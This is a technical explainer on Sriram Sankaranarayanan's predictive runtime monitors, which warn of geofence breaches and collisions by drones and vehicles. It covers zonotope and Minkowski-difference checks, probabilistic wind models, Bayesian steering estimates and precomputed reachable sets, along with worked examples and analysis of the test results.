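# Sriram Sankaranarayanan's work on predicting safety violations of drones and vehicles at run time

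## What a predictive monitor does, and the 2017 monitor for linear systems

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and reports when the system breaks a stated rule. The rule might require a drone to stay inside a permitted area or a car to stay clear of an obstacle. A report that arrives with the violation is too late to prevent it, so a predictive monitor works out where the vehicle could be a short time from now and warns before the violation happens. The monitor's horizon is how far ahead it predicts, in seconds or time steps.

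Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, has worked on a series of such monitors. According to CU Boulder's page *Sriram Sankaranarayanan*, the professor joined the faculty in 2009, after a doctorate at Stanford and a research post at NEC Laboratories, and became department chair in July 2026. Xin Chen, the co-author of the first monitor, later moved to the University of Dayton. Hansol Yoon and Yi Chou, who worked on the later monitors, are former doctoral students. Eric Frew is a professor at Boulder.

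### Why predict at run time

Proving a vehicle safe before it leaves the ground would be ideal, but it is difficult. Sankaranarayanan explains why in the talk slides *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a drone coming in to land. The drone is part of a loop in which cameras and lidar feed a neural network, the network drives the actuators, the actuators move the drone, and the drone's new position changes what the cameras see. Verification before flight starts from a set of initial states, considers everything the whole loop could do from there, and checks whether any of it reaches an unsafe set. A predictive monitor observes the drone's current state and recent past during flight, and predicts only where it could go next.

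The first approach, reachability analysis, tries to compute a system's reachable set, which is the set of all states the system could be in at a given future time. Exact computation is rarely possible, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's survey, *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports that these tools can handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but only tens of variables when the dynamics are nonlinear. A neural network in the control loop makes the analysis harder, because the tool has to bound the network's output at every control step and push that whole range through the equations of motion. Random simulation is easier, but it can miss rare failures. The survey mentions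 systems in which nearly 100 million simulated runs missed a violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

Doing all this in flight is harder still. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems* (2019), Yoon, Chou and colleagues wrote that the best tools of the day could not analyse a drone together with its autopilot fast enough, and that the autopilot is often proprietary, so outsiders have no model of it to analyse. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, still describe tight reachability methods for nonlinear systems as typically too intensive to run online. For some nonlinear systems, though, analysis is now fast enough to use in flight. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a pursuit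 problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds and one with four in 16, on a single workstation graphics card. But their solver assumes the best possible control and the worst disturbance, rather than analysing what a particular autopilot would do, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Sankaranarayanan and Chen avoided the problem by leaving the controller out of the analysis. Their monitor analyzes only the plant, which is the physical system without its controller, and disturbances, which are influences on the plant that the controller does not choose, such as wind. It checks whether any sequence of controls could keep the plant safe, so it works the same way whether the real controller is a trade secret or a neural network.

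Yoon and colleagues explain that this choice can lead to two kinds of error. A state can pass the test because a way out exists, but the actual controller may fail to take it, so a violation occurs without a warning (a missed violation). A state can also fail the test and the wind then stay mild, so the monitor warns of a violation that never occurs (a false alarm). Allowing only the range of inputs that the real controller uses can narrow the gap between the test and the system's actual behavior, but does not close it.

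The any-controller question is still a natural one. Han, Li and Yin (2025) ask it in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems*, for rules with a more complicated structure in time. Their example is a vehicle that approaches an obstacle too fast for any braking to help. Their monitor treats the rule as already broken, though the vehicle has not hit anything yet. Because their model contains no disturbance, an alarm means that the violation is certain, which would not hold if the model included wind.

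A warning is only useful if something can act on it. This is usually done with the Simplex architecture, which Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) describe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* as having three components. An advanced controller, too complex to verify, normally drives the plant. A simpler baseline controller is proven to keep the plant safe starting from any state in a "recoverable region". Switching logic hands control to the baseline controller when the plant is about to leave that region. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built versions of this architecture for a pendulum and a small rover. An any-controller monitor only partly suits it, because showing that some sequence of controls would save the vehicle does not show that the baseline controller would produce that sequence.

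### The 2017 monitor

In *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2017) treat plants of the form ẋ = Ax + Bu + Cd, where x is the state, u the control input, d the disturbance, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. The controller chooses u at the start of each time step of length δ and holds it until the next, while d may vary at any moment. The values of u and d stay within known ranges U and D, respectively. A state is *controllable* if there is a sequence of N inputs from U that puts the plant in the safe set S after N steps, whatever values d takes within D.

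This game favours the disturbance because the control side must choose its whole sequence of inputs in advance, and the disturbance is then chosen as the worst case for that sequence. A real controller measures the state at every step and can correct for a gust, so a good one could prevent a violation starting from some of the states that fail the test.

Linearity makes the test cheap, because the future state is a sum of separate parts:

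x(Nδ) = Φᴺx(0) + (Φᴺ⁻¹Ψu₁ + … + ΦΨu₍N−1₎ + Ψu₍N₎) + the accumulated disturbance

Here Φ advances the state by one step and Ψ gives the effect of one step's input. Neither matrix depends on the plant's current state, so the monitor's designer can compute both offline and leave the state and the inputs as symbols.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan enclose the set of possible accumulated disturbances in a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre point and adding a list of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. For instance, a zonotope centred at the origin with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) is a hexagon. It is quick to apply a matrix to a zonotope, by multiplying the centre and generators by the matrix, and to add two zonotopes, by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators.

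At run time, the monitor keeps a watch list of at most N predictions, each for a different future step. At every step it reads the current state and input, and reports immediately if the state is already unsafe. It substitutes the new values into each prediction, which then has one fewer unknown input. Then it adds a new prediction N steps ahead, checks the whole list, and drops the prediction that is about to expire. The designer has to fill the list at the beginning, because starting with an empty list would leave the first N − 1 steps uncovered.

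The check uses the Minkowski difference. For two sets A and B, the difference A ⊖ B contains every point a such that a + b lies in A for every b in B. For example, subtracting [−1, 1] from [0, 10] leaves [1, 9]. The monitor subtracts from the safe set the part of the prediction that is already known and the disturbance zonotope, neither of which the controller's future inputs can affect. The result is the set of control contributions that would make the plant end up safe under any permitted disturbance. The monitor then checks whether this set overlaps the set of contributions that the remaining inputs can make within their limits. If the sets overlap, the prediction passes. Otherwise, the monitor sends an alert. A linear-programming solver can do this check, so the monitor never has to search through disturbances one by one.

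### A worked example

The paper's example has one state variable, x, with dynamics ẋ = −x + u + d, where u is in [0, 2] and d is in [−0.5, 0.5]. It uses steps of 0.02 seconds and N = 3. The safe set is [4.71, 5]. Without input, x decays towards zero, so the control has to counteract this decay.

The prediction for 0.06 seconds ahead is 0.9418x₀ + 0.0190u₁ + 0.0194u₂ + 0.0198u₃, plus a disturbance of at most 0.01 + 0.0098 + 0.0096 = 0.0294 in either direction. Suppose x₀ = 5 and u₁ = 0. The known part is then 4.7090, and the disturbance widens it to [4.6796, 4.7384]. Part of that range lies below 4.71. To bring all of it into the safe set, u₂ and u₃ must together add at least 4.71 − 4.6796 = 0.0304 and at most 5 − 4.7384 = 0.2616. (The paper prints 4.7284 and 0.2716 for the two upper ends, but these errors don't change the result.) Since u₂ and u₃ can each be anything from 0 to 2, together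 they can add anything from 0 to 0.0784. This overlaps the required range, so the state passes. Setting both inputs to 0.8 would be enough.

One step later, the monitor reads x = 4.9 and an input of 1.5. The same prediction is now 4.7370 + 0.0198u₃ ± 0.0198. Even with u₃ = 0, it covers [4.7172, 4.7568], which is inside the safe set.

### What the theorems say

The first theorem shows that a prediction that passes the check is controllable. An alert means only that the state might be uncontrollable, partly because the zonotope may be larger than the true set of disturbances. The monitor checks each prediction on the list separately, and each may rely on a different control sequence, so the theorem does not guarantee a single sequence that keeps the plant safe at all N steps. It also does not cover the moments between steps.

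The second theorem guarantees an alert at least one step before the plant enters an unsafe state. At that point the monitor already has the input, and its prediction contains every state the plant could reach under that input. If any of those states is unsafe, the monitor sends an alert. This holds for any controller, but the theorem does not guarantee more than one step of warning.

Both theorems depend on the plant model, an accurate state reading, and above all the disturbance bounds. If the disturbance range in the example were [−1.5, 1.5], the control would have to add at least 0.0892, more than the 0.0784 available, and the state that passed would raise an alert. The example also breaks its own disturbance bounds. Its third reading is x = 4.8, but from 4.9 with an input of 1.5, the plant can fall only to about 4.82 if d stays above −0.5. A fall to 4.8 would take a disturbance of roughly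 −1.65. In a real vehicle, such a disturbance would void both guarantees, and the algorithm doesn't test for it. Wind has no obvious hard limit, which is one reason the 2019 monitor instead requires safety with a given probability.

### Tests

Chen and Sankaranarayanan tried the monitor on seven simulated control problems, among them a cruise control, an inverted pendulum and an F16 aircraft. Each problem came in three variants, with different disturbance ranges and differently tuned controllers. That makes 21 tests, and each consisted of 100 runs. Some of the results:

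| Test | Control range | Disturbance range | No alert | Alert, stayed safe | Unsafe, one step's warning | Unsafe, earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cruise control | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.1, 0.1] | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, cruise control | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| 3, cruise control | [−1.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, motor speed | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 82 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
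| 17, F16 | [−1, 1] | [−0.2, 0.2] | 2 | 35 | 0 | 63 |

Tests 2 and 3 of the cruise control used the same disturbance. In test 2, every run triggered an alert and 15 became unsafe. No run triggered an alert in test 3, which had a wider control range and a controller tuned to use it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan have this use in mind when they say that alarms can help to improve a controller.

They prefer to call alerts without a violation "near misses" rather than false alarms, because a worse disturbance could have caused a failure. The number of such alerts still matters to an operator who has to decide whether to react. Over all 21 tests, the monitor raised an alert in 342 of the 2,100 runs, and the plant stayed safe in 179 of those, slightly more than half.

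The monitor was fast enough for the models tested, which had between one and five state variables. With the linear-programming solver, a monitoring step took between about 0.5 and 6 milliseconds on average. The slowest step took 10.4 milliseconds, in a test with a time step of 20 milliseconds.

However, the prediction horizons were only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds (ten steps in most tests and twenty for the aircraft-pitch problem). The monitor gave a warning in all 163 unsafe runs, as the second theorem guarantees when disturbances stay within their bounds. In the 18 unsafe runs of the motor-speed test, the warning came 0.05 seconds before the violation.

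## A monitor that warns when a drone may leave its permitted area

A geofence is a virtual boundary inside which a drone may fly. A few seconds' warning that a drone is about to leave it can give air traffic managers time to take defensive measures. Yoon and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Stevens and colleagues, that draws a smaller fence inside the real one and reports when the drone crosses it. But a fixed margin doesn't account for speed or direction, so a drone drifting slowly along the fence sets off the same warning as one flying straight at it.

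In 2019, Yoon, Chou, Chen, Frew and Sankaranarayanan published a monitor that predicts the drone's position instead. Like the 2017 monitor, it checks whether any sequence of controls could keep the vehicle safe. The main change is that it models wind with a probability distribution rather than hard limits.

### A flight model fitted to recent data

The model treats the drone as a particle obeying Newton's laws, with its acceleration as the control input. Time advances in steps of δ = 0.4 seconds, the interval at which the drone sent data. In each of the three directions, the position x and velocity v change as follows:

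x(t+δ) = x(t) + δv(t) + ½δ²u(t) + e(t+δ)

v(t+δ) = v(t) + δu(t) + e′(t+δ)

Here u is the acceleration, and e and e′ are the errors in the predicted position and velocity. The errors account for wind, GPS inaccuracy and everything about a real aircraft that a particle model leaves out.

These errors follow patterns, so recent errors help to predict the next one. A steady headwind, for instance, holds the drone back at every step. Yoon and colleagues use an autoregressive model, which predicts each error as a weighted sum of the last few errors of the same kind, plus a random term w. In their example, the weights for the x position are 0.57 for the latest error and 0.39 for the one before. If those errors were 0.5 and 0.3 metres, the model predicts a next error of about 0.40 metres, plus w.

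Yoon and colleagues find the weights by running the particle model over recorded flight data and recording its error at each step. This gives thousands of equations for a handful of unknown weights, and no choice of weights satisfies them all. Ridge regression picks the weights c that minimise ‖Ac − b‖² + α‖c‖². Each row of A lists the past errors at one moment, and b lists the errors that followed. The first term measures the misfit, the second penalises large weights, and the constant α sets the balance between them. The remaining misfit is the random term w, which they model as Gaussian noise. They report that this fits all their data very well.

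Fitting the model to nearly 2,000 data points takes less than 0.1 seconds. A monitor could therefore refit the model in flight as the wind or payload changes, but the 2019 version keeps it fixed.

Both the particle equations and the error model are linear, so the mathematics of the 2017 monitor still applies. However, the linear particle equations make the drone rather idealised. It can stop in mid-air and fly backwards, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do. The 2020 collision monitor uses nonlinear vehicle models instead.

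### Turning a probability into a linear program

Yoon and colleagues call a state θ-viable for a future time Nδ if some sequence of N permitted control inputs puts the drone inside the safe set F at that time with probability at least θ. In practice θ is close to 1. The definition doesn't require the drone to stay inside F before time Nδ.

Testing θ-viability directly would mean searching over control sequences and calculating a probability for each, which is slow. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by choosing, in advance, a set Z that contains the noise over all N steps with probability at least θ. They then look for a control sequence that is safe for every noise value in Z. Such a sequence keeps the drone safe whenever the noise falls in Z, and so with probability at least θ. θ-viability can hold even when no such sequence exists, because a sequence that fails for a few values in Z may be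 safe for many values outside it.

With the probability gone, the rest resembles the 2017 check. The monitor shrinks the safe set by the possible effects of the noise (a Minkowski difference) and tests whether the controls can bring the drone into what is left. Suppose that the safe set consists of all points with Px ≤ q, where each row of P and q describes one flat face of the geofence. For each row, the designer finds the largest value that the noise can add to the left-hand side and subtracts it from q. The paper's lemma says the smallest value, but that is a slip. If the rule is x ≤ 100 and the noise can add anything from −3 to 3, subtracting the maximum gives x ≤ 97, as it should. Subtracting the minimum would give x ≤ 103 and enlarge the safe set. (The minimum is correct for rules written with ≥, which the preceding lemma covers.)

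All this happens before the flight. During the flight, the monitor reads the current state and control input, and a linear-programming solver searches for later inputs that would bring the drone into the shrunken set. Because the current input is fixed, the test also shows whether the drone can still reach that set after this input. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this could be the basis of a shield, a component that corrects dangerous commands before they reach the aircraft.

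The paper's example of Z is an ellipsoid around zero that covers the noise in all steps at once. With six noise terms per step and 30 steps, the noise has 180 components, and an ellipsoid that contains it with probability 0.95 extends about 14.6 standard deviations in every direction. A single flat boundary needs a margin of only 1.645 standard deviations for the same probability, so a monitor that used the ellipsoid would raise alarms far from the fence.

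### One flat boundary

A geofence usually covers a large area, so a drone that leaves it normally crosses a single face, away from the corners. Yoon and colleagues therefore check one face at a time. The safe set is then every point x with c·x ≥ d, where c points inwards from the boundary, so only the drone's position along c matters.

The monitor doesn't need a solver, because each future input has its own upper and lower limits and adds to c·x(Nδ) independently of the others. The sequence that maximizes c·x(Nδ) therefore sets each input to whichever limit adds more. The monitor adds these contributions to those of the current input and the starting state, and passes the state if the total is at least d + M, where M is the margin for noise.

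For the particle model, the best control sequence is always full acceleration away from the fence, whatever the horizon, because accelerating away at any step leaves the drone further from the fence at the end. Over three steps, an acceleration of 1 m/s² moves the drone 0.40 metres by the end if applied in the first step, 0.24 metres if applied in the second and 0.08 metres if applied in the third. This fixes a weakness of the 2017 monitor, in which passes at different steps could rely on different control sequences, because the same manoeuvre now accounts for all of them.

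The noise also reduces to a single Gaussian number, whose variance is the sum of the individual variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. (The paper describes the standard deviation as a weighted sum of the individual standard deviations, which is wrong for independent noise. Two equally weighted terms with standard deviations of 3 and 4 metres combine to 5 metres, not 7.)

Yoon and colleagues choose M so that the noise lies between −M and M with probability θ. For θ = 0.95, M is 1.96 standard deviations. But noise that pushes the drone away from the fence is harmless, so 1.645 standard deviations would be enough to guard against noise in the other direction. If the standard deviation is 3 metres, the margin is 5.9 metres when 4.9 would be enough.

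The same calculation can give a degree of risk instead of a yes or no. The monitor calculates how far inside the boundary the drone would be after the best manoeuvre if there were no noise, then finds the largest θ for which that distance is enough margin. If the distance is 6 metres and the standard deviation is 3 metres, the largest θ is about 0.954. The true probability of being inside is higher, about 0.977, again because half of the excluded noise is harmless. An operator could watch θ fall as the drone nears the boundary. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026) develops a similar idea into graded warnings, with an advisory level that begins while the drone is still at a safe distance from a no-fly zone.

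### Why the monitor checks every horizon

Suppose a drone is 20 metres from the fence and flying straight at it at 10 m/s. It has just begun to brake at 2 m/s², the most the model allows, and there is no noise. After T seconds it will be 10T − T² metres from where it started, so it is inside the fence whenever that distance is at most 20 metres.

| Step | Time ahead (s) | Distance from start (m) | Result |
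|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 18.24 | pass |
| 7 | 2.8 | 20.16 | alarm |
| 12 | 4.8 | 24.96 | alarm |
| 18 | 7.2 | 20.16 | alarm |
| 19 | 7.6 | 18.24 | pass |
| 30 | 12.0 | −24.00 | pass |

The drone needs 25 metres to stop, so it will certainly cross the fence. The monitors for steps 7 to 18 raise an alarm, but the monitor for step 19 does not, because by then the drone could have turned back and re-entered the permitted area. A single monitor looking 12 seconds ahead would have missed the crossing. Yoon and colleagues mention this effect in their evaluation and run monitors for all steps up to N in parallel.

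The example also shows how late the alarms can come. Suppose that earlier the same drone is cruising towards the fence at a steady 10 m/s. It covers 4 metres during the current step and then needs 25 metres to stop, so the first alarm comes when the fence is about 29 metres away. The drone will then cross the fence in less than three seconds if it keeps going, and to stay inside it must start braking fully within the current 0.4-second step. No monitor raises an alarm before that point, even if the autopilot is not going to slow down.

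Noise makes the alarm come sooner. With a standard deviation of 3 metres and θ = 0.95, the margin adds almost 6 metres, or 0.6 seconds at this speed. That extra time gives an operator a realistic chance of preventing the breach.

### What a pass or an alarm proves

A pass proves that some manoeuvre would put the drone inside the fence at the given step with probability at least θ, but not that the autopilot will carry it out. The threshold θ applies to each step separately, not to the whole flight. With θ = 0.95, the manoeuvre could have up to a 5% chance of failing at each of 30 steps. Those chances could add up to more than 100%, so the passes together don't guarantee any minimum probability of staying inside throughout. With θ = 0.999, they add up to at most 3%, so the manoeuvre would keep the drone inside at all 30 steps with probability at least 0.97.

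Checking faces separately can also miss a possible violation. In a corridor 10 metres wide with a noise margin of 6 metres, a drone might pass the check for each wall, although no position is at least 6 metres from both. The full check with a linear program would catch this, since the shrunken safe set would be empty.

An alarm means only that the check found no suitable control sequence. It may have missed one because its noise set was too cautious. Like the 2017 check, it also considers only controls chosen in advance. In a narrow corridor, a controller that corrects for gusts could keep the drone safe when no fixed sequence would. Yoon and colleagues cite slower methods by Vinod and colleagues that handle the probabilities more directly, and leave measuring the gap to future work.

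Near a single flat boundary, though, corrections make no difference, because full acceleration away from it is the best response to any gust. The monitor is too cautious there because its margin is symmetric. If it used 1.645 standard deviations, an alarm at θ = 0.95 would mean exactly that no controller could reach that probability at that step, given the model, the current input and the acceleration limits.

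In their test, Yoon and colleagues set the acceleration limits at ±2 m/s² after looking at the accelerations in the flight data. If a drone can brake at 4 m/s², it would stop from 10 m/s in 12.5 metres, and the alarms in the braking example would be false. If its autopilot never brakes harder than 1 m/s², it needs 50 metres, and the monitor would raise no alarm in some states from which the autopilot will certainly breach the fence. Narrower limits give earlier alarms and fewer missed violations, but more false alarms when the controller can brake harder than the limits assume.

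The probabilities also depend on the noise model, which assumes that the random terms are independent across time steps and across directions. A gust stronger or longer than any in the training data would break that assumption. The published derivation also assumes that the drone's current state is known exactly, though Yoon and colleagues say that the method can easily handle uncertainty about it. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor that bounds the risk of entering a no-fly zone when an attacker may have shifted the position measurements by a limited amount, and reports flight tests on a small quadrotor.

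A monitor can predict what the autopilot will do if its guidance algorithm and waypoints are known. *Run-time Assurance for UAVs using Stochastic Modeling and Reachability Analysis* (Yoon, Chou and colleagues, 2018), a student-forum paper, describes a prototype that used this approach to predict collisions with fixed obstacles up to 25 seconds ahead. On flight data, the prototype correctly predicted 94 of 100 collisions, was inconclusive on the other six, and falsely predicted a collision in 5 of 100 safe cases. But computing the 100 sampled trajectories for a prediction took 6 seconds, which is 15 time steps of the later monitor.

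### The test on flight data

The data came from a Talon drone with a Pixhawk autopilot, which flew over the Pawnee National Grassland in the summer of 2017. The recording lasted about 4,500 seconds. Yoon and colleagues discarded the first 800 seconds, when the drone took off and loitered, and fitted the model to the next 800, which left about 2,900 seconds for testing. The residuals were smallest when the model used the last four errors of each kind. The model had 30 state variables: three positions, three velocities and 24 past errors.

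They then drew 250 random flat boundaries across the recorded flight and ran 30 monitors for each boundary, one for each prediction horizon from 1 to 30 steps (0.4 to 12 seconds). They counted a violation whenever the drone was outside a boundary after being inside it one step earlier. For each violation, they checked how early the first alarm came and which of the 30 monitors had predicted it. For each alarm, they checked whether the drone was outside the boundary at the exact step the monitor had predicted.

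The monitors missed fewer than 1% of violations, and the false-alarm rate was below 0.3%. These are good results for such a simple model, but the overall rates combine monitors with different horizons, and warning one step ahead is much easier than warning 12 seconds ahead. In 12 seconds, full acceleration can move the drone 144 metres from where it would otherwise have been, so the monitor with the longest horizon will usually find a possible path out of the permitted area. The paper's introduction gives both rates but does not specify what the 0.3% is a share of. It would be negligible as a share of all alarms, but as a share of all time steps it would allow up to about 22 false alarms per monitor and boundary over the 2,900 seconds.

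The researchers also drew the imaginary boundaries after the flight, so the autopilot was just following its waypoints and had no reason to brake or turn at them. The test therefore measured how well the monitor predicts crossings by a drone that makes no attempt to avoid them. An autopilot that respects the geofence would often brake near the edge, where small errors in the assumed acceleration limits matter most. All the data came from one flight in an estimated average wind of 3 m/s, and there were no detailed wind measurements to show how individual gusts affected the monitor's predictions.

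## A collision monitor that estimates steering and looks up reachable sets

The geofence monitor's alarms can come late because it allows for any possible manoeuvre. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) instead presents a monitor that estimates the vehicle's current steering from its recent motion, then computes where the vehicle could go if the steering changes only gradually. Unlike the two earlier monitors, it also handles nonlinear vehicle models.

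The monitor's output is meant to be an upper bound on the probability that the vehicle will be inside an obstacle at a chosen future time.

### Two vehicle models

Both models describe motion in a horizontal plane. In the Dubins model, the state consists of the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading ψ. The inputs are the rate of change of speed, uᵥ, and the rate of change of heading, uψ. Over a time step h:

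x(t+h) = x(t) + (hv(t) + ½h²uᵥ) cos ψ(t)

y(t+h) = y(t) + (hv(t) + ½h²uᵥ) sin ψ(t)

v(t+h) = v(t) + huᵥ

ψ(t+h) = ψ(t) + huψ

The sine and cosine make the model nonlinear. They also tie the motion to the heading, so the vehicle cannot slide sideways as the particle in the 2019 model could.

The coordinated-turn model describes an aircraft flying along an arc at constant speed. Its one unknown input is the turn rate Ω. In each step the velocity rotates through the angle Ωh:

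vx(t+h) = vx(t) cos(Ωh) − vy(t) sin(Ωh)

vy(t+h) = vx(t) sin(Ωh) + vy(t) cos(Ωh)

The position moves along the corresponding arc. For example, an aircraft flying at 15 m/s and turning at 0.1 radians per second follows a circle with a radius of 150 metres. Chou and colleagues add a random change to the velocity at each step, because a real aircraft does not hold its speed exactly.

### Estimating the steering

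The monitor receives noisy measurements of position and velocity but not of the inputs, which it estimates with Bayes' rule. The rule turns a prior (the probabilities before an observation) into a posterior (the probabilities after it). For most nonlinear models the posterior has no simple formula, so Chou and colleagues consider only a fixed grid of possible inputs u₁, …, u_K. For each one, the monitor runs the model forward one step from the last measured state and calculates how likely the new measurement would be. It multiplies this likelihood by the input's prior probability, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

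Before the next step, the monitor mixes the posterior with a fixed distribution p₀, usually one that gives every grid point the same probability:

P(u) = (1 − ε) · posterior(u) + ε · p₀(u)

The tests used ε = 0.3. For example, suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s and the grid has only three turn rates, all equally likely at first. One step (0.4 seconds) later, the drone's sideways velocity is measured as 0.4 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s.

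| Turn rate (rad/s) | Predicted sideways velocity (m/s) | Posterior | Prior for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.003 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.659 | 0.561 |

Mixing gives each of the three turn rates a probability of at least 0.1 at the start of every step. Without it, a long straight flight would drive the probabilities of both turns towards zero, and the monitor would need many measurements to detect that a turn had begun.

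### From a turn rate to a reachable set

For each grid point, the monitor needs the reachable set N steps ahead. Chou and colleagues calculate it with a "forward model" that replaces probabilities with hard limits. They cut off the noise distribution at an interval that contains the noise with a probability such as 0.99, and treat the measurement error the same way. They also limit how much the inputs can drift per step. In the coordinated-turn model, the limit is 0.3 m/s for each velocity component and 0.045 for the turn rate.

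The simplest way to propagate such limits is to store one interval per variable, but this loses track of how the variables depend on each other. Suppose the true set is a square, and the vehicle's motion rotates it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. If this happened at each of 15 steps, the box would end up about 180 times too wide. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, and predictions for turning vehicles are especially prone to it.

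Taylor models reduce the problem because they represent each variable as a polynomial in shared symbols, plus a small interval that covers the approximation error. If a heading is 0.1 + 0.05s radians, where s is any number from −1 to 1, its sine is 0.0998 + 0.0498s, give or take 0.0002. Later calculations can still use s, so they preserve the link between the heading and everything that depends on it. Chou and colleagues adapted the Taylor polynomials of Flow*, an earlier reachability tool by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, and stored each final set as a zonotope.

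The monitor then checks which sets touch the obstacle and adds up the posterior probabilities of their grid points. This sum should be an upper bound on the collision probability. No permitted motion from an input ends in a collision if the input's set does not touch the obstacle, and the monitor counts an input's whole probability even if only a small part of its set overlaps the obstacle.

In the paper's example with the Dubins model, a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s slows to a measured 1.85 m/s within half a second, and the monitor estimates the risk that it will be inside an obstacle 2 seconds after the start. The grid has 400 combinations of acceleration and turning. Chou and colleagues first simulated trajectories from each grid point and added up the probabilities of those that hit the obstacle, which gave a risk of 0.047. The reachable sets gave 0.0862, which is higher because simulations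 can miss collisions and the sets are over-approximations.

### Moving the work offline

Calculating one of these sets takes between 1 and about 14 seconds, which is too slow for the monitor to do in flight. Chou and colleagues use the symmetry of the models to calculate the sets beforehand. Starting 100 metres further east moves the reachable set 100 metres east, and changing the starting heading rotates the set by the same angle. They therefore only need to calculate sets for a vehicle that starts at the origin, pointing along the x axis, with different speeds and starting inputs.

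They divide speeds from 0 to 30 m/s into intervals of 0.1 m/s and calculate a reachable set for each combination of speed interval and grid point. This takes 5,600 calculations for the coordinated-turn model and 4,000 for the Dubins example. In flight, the monitor looks up the sets for the current speed, rotates and shifts them to the vehicle's position, and checks them against the obstacle. The stored sets don't depend on where the obstacle is, so they would also work for a moving one, although the tests used only stationary obstacles.

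The symmetry is exact only if disturbances have no preferred direction. A steady wind affects a drone differently as the drone turns, so the velocity limits in the forward model have to be wide enough to cover the difference.

### The replay test

Chou and colleagues used data from the same Talon flight as the 2019 study. They randomly picked 100 straight and 100 curved segments, each about 14 seconds long, and placed imaginary 5 × 5 metre obstacles on the flight path or at set distances from it. The monitor used 8 seconds of data to estimate the turn rate, then predicted 2, 4 or 6 seconds ahead. It declared a collision if the summed probability reached 0.95.

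For comparison, they tested a sampling method that ran 100 simulations from each grid point instead of using reachable sets, with the same threshold. The false alarms in the table are those of the reachable-set monitor, by distance between the obstacle and the flight path:

| Horizon and path | Collisions caught, reachable sets | Collisions caught, sampling | False alarms, 10 m | 20 m | 50 m | 70 m | 100 m | 200 m |
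|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s, straight | 100% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 s, curved | 100% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 s, straight | 100% | 10% | 100% | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 s, curved | 100% | 11% | 99% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 s, straight | 100% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 s, curved | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

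When predicting 2 seconds ahead, the monitor was right every time. At 6 seconds, it still missed nothing, but it flagged almost every obstacle within 50 metres of the path, which would make it hard to use in crowded places.

Most of this comes from the forward model. If a drone is flying straight at 15 m/s and its turn rate rises by 0.045 radians per second at every step, it ends up about 1.6 metres to the side after 2 seconds, 15 metres after 4 and 42 metres after 6. The permitted velocity changes can add roughly 1, 5 and 13 metres to those distances. All of these positions belong in the reachable set, although few real flights would go there. By the last step, the turn rate has reached 0.63 radians per second. If the drone never turned faster than 0.15 radians per second, adding that limit to the forward model would cut the sideways distance at 6 seconds from 42 metres to about 28.

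The sampling method almost never raised a false alarm (its highest false alarm rate was 2%, for obstacles 10 metres away at 6 seconds). A threshold well below 0.95 might therefore have caught many more collisions with few extra false alarms. Chou and colleagues report only one threshold, so the test does not show how the two methods compare when each is tuned well.

The amount of test data is also unclear. Two hundred segments of 14 seconds add up to 2,800 seconds, but the paper reports only 800 seconds of flight, so the segments must overlap. Sankaranarayanan's later talk slides list 45 minutes of data, which would leave little overlap. If 800 seconds is correct, at most 57 segments could be separate. Even with 57 independent trials, a perfect record would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

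The reachable-set monitor was faster than sampling, taking about 0.10 seconds per prediction at every horizon, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 seconds. Sampling therefore took longer than the 0.4 seconds between measurements. These times are for Matlab code on a laptop, not on a drone's onboard computer. The offline calculations took less than four hours on 25 processor cores. More precise sets would lengthen only this offline stage, so Chou and colleagues see them as the natural way to reduce false alarms.

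### How firm is the upper bound?

The bound is most useful when it is low, because it then rules out a high risk. But with a threshold of 0.95, the absence of an alarm guarantees only that the collision probability is below 95%. In the three-rate example above, if only the set for a turn rate of 0.1 touched the obstacle, the bound would be 0.659 and the monitor would give no alarm. To be assured that the risk is below 5%, an operator would have to set the threshold at 0.05 and accept at least as many false alarms as in the table.

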